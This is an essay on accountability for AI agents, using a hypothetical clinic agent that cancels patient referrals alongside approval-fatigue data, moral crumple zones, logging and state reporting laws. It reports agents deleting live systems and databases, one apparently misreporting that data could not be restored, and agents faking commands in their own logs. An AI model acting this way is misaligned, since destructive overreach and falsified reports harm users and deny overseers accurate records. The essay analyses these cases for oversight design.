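*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a boss, a court, a professional body or a parliament. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be formal, like a fine, or informal, like an uncomfortable television interview. The forum may decide not to impose any, but Bovens would not call the relationship accountability if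 consequences were impossible. Openness alone is not enough either, because the clinic could publish a list of its agent's edits every month and a patient who read it might still have nobody to question.

### Explaining without being to blame

A person may owe an explanation for a harm even if she lacked the control and knowledge that blame requires. The manager who tried out the agent for a month and had no warning of the cancellations did nothing wrong. She was still in charge of the list, so the two patients can reasonably ask her what happened. Until she explains what she tested and what she knew, they can't know that she is blameless. A duty to explain would not work if it applied only to guilty people, because the forum needs the explanation to find out who is guilty.

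Compensation doesn't replace an explanation. A court is a forum in Bovens's sense, and at a trial the patient's lawyer could question the manager under oath and demand the agent's records. But if the clinic's insurer settles the claim before trial, the patient gets her money and nobody has to explain anything. Strict liability might make explanations even rarer, since she could win without finding out what the clinic did wrong.

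Several forums may want an account of the same event, which Bovens calls the problem of "many eyes". A court would ask whether the clinic broke the law, a health inspector whether other patients are in danger, and a nursing council whether a nurse should have noticed. The clinic could satisfy one forum but not another.

A forum also has to decide whom to question when many people contributed. According to Bovens, it can hold to account the organisation, its most senior person, any member at all, or each individual for their own contribution. Bovens considers the individual approach the fairest, but it only works if the forum can establish who did what. A patient can't know whether she lost her place because of the manager's target, the agent's permissions or the developer's training. The clinic is much better placed to find out, so it makes sense for her to question the clinic as an organisation,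 and for the clinic to question its staff and the developer. Questioning the agent would not be enough, because it has nothing to lose if its explanation is false.

### How well people check an agent's requests

Companies often promise that a human will approve an agent's important actions. Requiring approval gives a forum somebody to question, but it prevents harm only if the human reads the requests.

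Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so that figure doesn't prove that users are careless. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

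Anthropic published the result while replacing most approval requests with an automated check, so it had a reason to show that human approval works badly. The testers also had less to lose than real users, because they were not working on their own projects. But low stakes can't easily explain why testers got worse during a session, since the stakes stayed the same. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem "approval fatigue".

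If the clinic's agent wrongly removes a patient in 1% of its 300 daily edits, as in the earlier example, it makes 15 wrongful removals in a five-day week. A clerk who had to approve every edit, and was as alert as the average tester, would stop about two of them. If she had to approve only the edits that removed someone, she might have half a dozen to read each day and could look up every patient.

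People seem to pay more attention when an agent asks less often and about larger matters. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them before it starts work. Many of those users may have preferred a different approach, so the figure doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous plan. Still, the clinic's manager would be more likely to object to "cancel the two longest waits" in a plan than to notice two cancellations among 300 edits.

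Users also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an earlier Anthropic study, in which new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users did so more often. The experienced users also interrupted it more often during complex tasks, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. Watching and interrupting may work for an hour-long task that the user can undo, but not for a sudden deletion like the one at PocketOS.

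### The moral crumple zone

An approval step can also direct blame at the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human often takes the blame, even if that person had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the person who takes the blame protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

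One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but no instrument in the control room directly showed the relevant water level. The operators relied on a misleading reading, concluded that there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on "human error". The plant's managers had known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe but kept the reactor running.

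The idea also fits the 2018 Uber crash in Arizona, where only the operator faced charges. Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the Volvo's own automatic braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time, was off whenever Uber's software was driving. But the operator was looking down instead of at the road, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. So an operator can be a "crumple zone", taking blame that belongs to others, and still be at fault.

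Elish also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer, not the technicians. By the time the public heard about the overdoses, investigators had spent months on the case and had traced them to the manufacturer's software. The technicians also had no way of seeing the fault. This suggests that the nearest human is most likely to be blamed when the news comes out before the cause is known, and when that human seems to have been able to step in. A clerk who clicked "approve" on the two cancellations would be in that position.

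*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) warns that required approvals often work as "liability shields" for the organisation. It describes a December 2025 incident in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro, tasked with fixing a defect, deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon called this "user error" because an engineer's permissions were too broad. Its rule that two people must approve such changes covered human engineers but not agents.

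Amazon could have narrowed the permissions before the outage, as Medsker and Virmani themselves recommend, so they go too far in saying that no human could have prevented it. But they are right that nobody could have intervened once the deletion had started, and that the engineer did not write the approval rule.

They argue that a reviewer must know why the agent proposes an action, what information it used and whether anyone can undo the action. They say she also needs time to think about it, and software that blocks the action unless she approves it. At the clinic, a nurse would see that the patient had waited 60 days and had not had treatment, and the database would reject the cancellation unless she approved it.

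### Meaningful human control

People who design weapons and other autonomous systems face the same problem. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) points out that a person can be "in the loop" without being in control. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on affects what happens, but may have neither the information nor the options to do so sensibly. The paper introduced the tracking and tracing conditions, adapted from Fischer and Ravizza's account of guidance control.

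The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons. It borrows from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if their belief would have been different had the facts been different. The paper illustrates a failure of tracking with an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies. The classifier was detecting the snow that usually appeared in the background of the wolf photographs, so it answered correctly until someone showed it a husky in the snow.

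The same test works for the clinic's agent. On one possible list, the two patients who have waited longest urgently need a specialist. On another, both have recovered and no longer want an appointment. An agent that looks only at the average wait cancels both referrals whichever list it is given. This is the right action for the second list, but the agent takes it without regard to what the patients need, much as the classifier identified wolves correctly for the wrong reason.

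The condition leaves open whose reasons the system should track. They could be the designers' or lawmakers' reasons instead of the operator's, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system under meaningful control may serve bad aims. A manager who cared only about the figures might therefore say that her agent tracked her reasons perfectly. The answer has to be that the patients' need for treatment was a relevant reason and the agent ignored it. This is a moral judgement, so engineers cannot establish it by inspecting the software.

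Under the tracing condition, the person who understands the system and answers for it need not act at the last moment. An airline pilot, for example, normally follows the collision-avoidance system's instructions because there is no time to work out an alternative. Her main duty comes earlier, when she must check, or have somebody check, that the equipment will let her do what she ought to do. If she can't reasonably discover a fault, responsibility may trace back to the engineers or inspectors. Designers also have a duty to make such checks possible.

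This suits fast agents better than step-by-step approval. The clinic's manager has one good opportunity to think, when she sets the agent's target and permissions. If the developer gives her no way to see what the agent might do with them, the developer has to answer for that.

### Records that an account depends on

A manager who wants to explain the cancellations has to reconstruct them first. She needs at least four pieces of information.

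| Question | Record | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorised the work, and on what terms? | A dated instruction from an identifiable person | The manager asked for an average below 14 days |
| Which agent acted, and what could it do? | The agent's identity, version and permissions | It could edit or cancel any referral |
| What did it do? | A log made as each action happened | It cancelled two referrals |
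| Who answers for it? | A named owner who can stop the agent | Nobody, unless the clinic appoints someone |

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues proposed a way to connect the first two. Their method extends the standards that already let people sign in to one website with an account from another. The agent carries one digital credential that identifies the user, one that identifies the agent, and one that states what the user has authorised the agent to do. A database can check all three before it carries out a command.

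The clinic's manager could have issued a credential that let the agent move bookings until Friday but not remove anyone still waiting for treatment. The database would have rejected both cancellations. If she had left out the limit on removals, the credential would show that the clinic had made the cancellations possible, but not that she had thought about them.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, voluntary guidance published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority in January 2026, recommends that organisations limit what each agent can access, divide responsibilities clearly, require human approval at significant points such as irreversible actions, and check whether that approval still works. For the clinic, this would mean requiring human approval for removals from the list and naming someone to be responsible for the agent. Without real authority over the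 agent, that person would only be another crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they could not prevent.

The log has to be recorded at the time of the action, because an agent's later explanation may be false. Medsker and Virmani describe a 2025 incident in which an agent from the software company Replit wiped a customer's database and told him he could not restore it, but he then restored it himself. They say the agent lied, although it may have been mistaken.

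An agent may also tamper with a log it can reach. Wijk and colleagues found faked commands in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 agent records from the Hugging Face incident. In one, an agent appeared to run a command that prints the word "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". All the fakes they found were small and obvious tests, but subtler ones would have been harder to find. It is safer for the system that receives the commands to keep the log. At the clinic, that system is the referral database, which the agent should be able to change only through ordinary, recorded edits.

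A good log might show that the agent looked up how long the two patients had waited and never opened their medical notes. The patients would then know that their health had not affected the decision to cancel, even though the log would not fully explain why the agent made it.

Investigators can't tell from one clinic's log whether the same thing is happening elsewhere. *Who is responsible for agentic AI?* (Rens and Haller, 2025) recommends "trace codes" that would let them connect related failures. If ten clinics reported strange cancellations, a shared code could point to the same version of the same agent. The paper also recommends that companies disclose source code, but this would explain less, because a language model's behaviour depends mostly on the numbers it learned in training.

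### An outside investigation and its terms

An organisation that investigates itself chooses which questions to ask. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let outsiders investigate, and the terms it set show how much an investigator's access matters. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists what METR said before the inquiry a thorough investigation would need. Two of the three investigators worked for METR, and they got only part of what it had listed.

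| What METR had recommended | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Running all the models involved | No access to the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents |
| Complete records | Just over 90% of the message-board activity from 7 to 13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Outside the agreed scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site, over three visits |

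OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions for the inquiry, including one that OpenAI had asked to add, about whether the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned remedies were adequate. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general terms of the inquiry. It also commented on emphasis and tone. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

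Critics objected that the team was too small and the scope too narrow, and that it made no sense to analyse the agents' records with a model that had taken part in the attack. Some said nobody should call the inquiry independent, because OpenAI could edit the report and refuse to invite the investigators next time.

Wijk and colleagues partly concede this last point. They say they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions and say OpenAI removed nothing important except where the report notes it. Some evidence supports them. They disagreed in print with OpenAI's account of what mainly motivated the agents, and OpenAI invited them back twice after they had pointed out gaps in the data.

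By Bovens's definition, this was a weak form of accountability. OpenAI explained itself to people who could question it and publish a judgement, but it volunteered, helped choose the questions and faced no penalty from the inquiry. Bovens notes that ombudsmen and audit offices often can't impose consequences either, and depend on a parliament to act on their findings. The inquiry could work the same way if a court or legislature used its findings. California's lawsuit needs answers to the questions the inquiry left out, such as what OpenAI's safeguards missed.

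Some critics wanted the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash. The board can demand evidence and writes its own conclusions. Federal law bars lawyers from using its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which separates the search for an explanation from the question of who pays. AI companies might speak more freely under a similar rule, but victims would still need to be able to obtain the underlying facts in court.

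### Reporting and audit laws

Three American states have made some explanations compulsory.

| Law | In force | Who must answer | To whom | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers of the most powerful models, with extra duties for the largest companies | The state's Office of Emergency Services and its Attorney General | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
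| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Such developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | State authorities | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Large developers of such models | State authorities and independent auditors | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year |

California and New York can both seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, so their laws include the consequences that the METR inquiry lacked. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls the Illinois audit requirement the first of its kind in any state. The requirement's value will depend on who chooses the auditors and whether the auditors can set their own questions.

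The duty to report covers a narrower range of events than the word "incident" suggests. California's definition includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophe, such as one that kills more than 50 people. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so OpenAI and the state could disagree about whether it qualified. California keeps individual reports confidential and publishes anonymous summaries, so developers account for incidents to the state government rather than to the public.

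All three laws make developers answerable, but they don't make the clinic answerable to its patients. Older rules about medicine may do more for patients. In England, healthcare providers have had a legal "duty of candour" since 2014. If a mistake in care causes a patient significant harm, the provider must tell her, explain what it knows, apologise and say what it will investigate next. The apology does not count as an admission of liability. If a patient's condition got much worse because the agent had cancelled her referral, an English clinic would probably have to do all of this, whether or not anyone was to blame.
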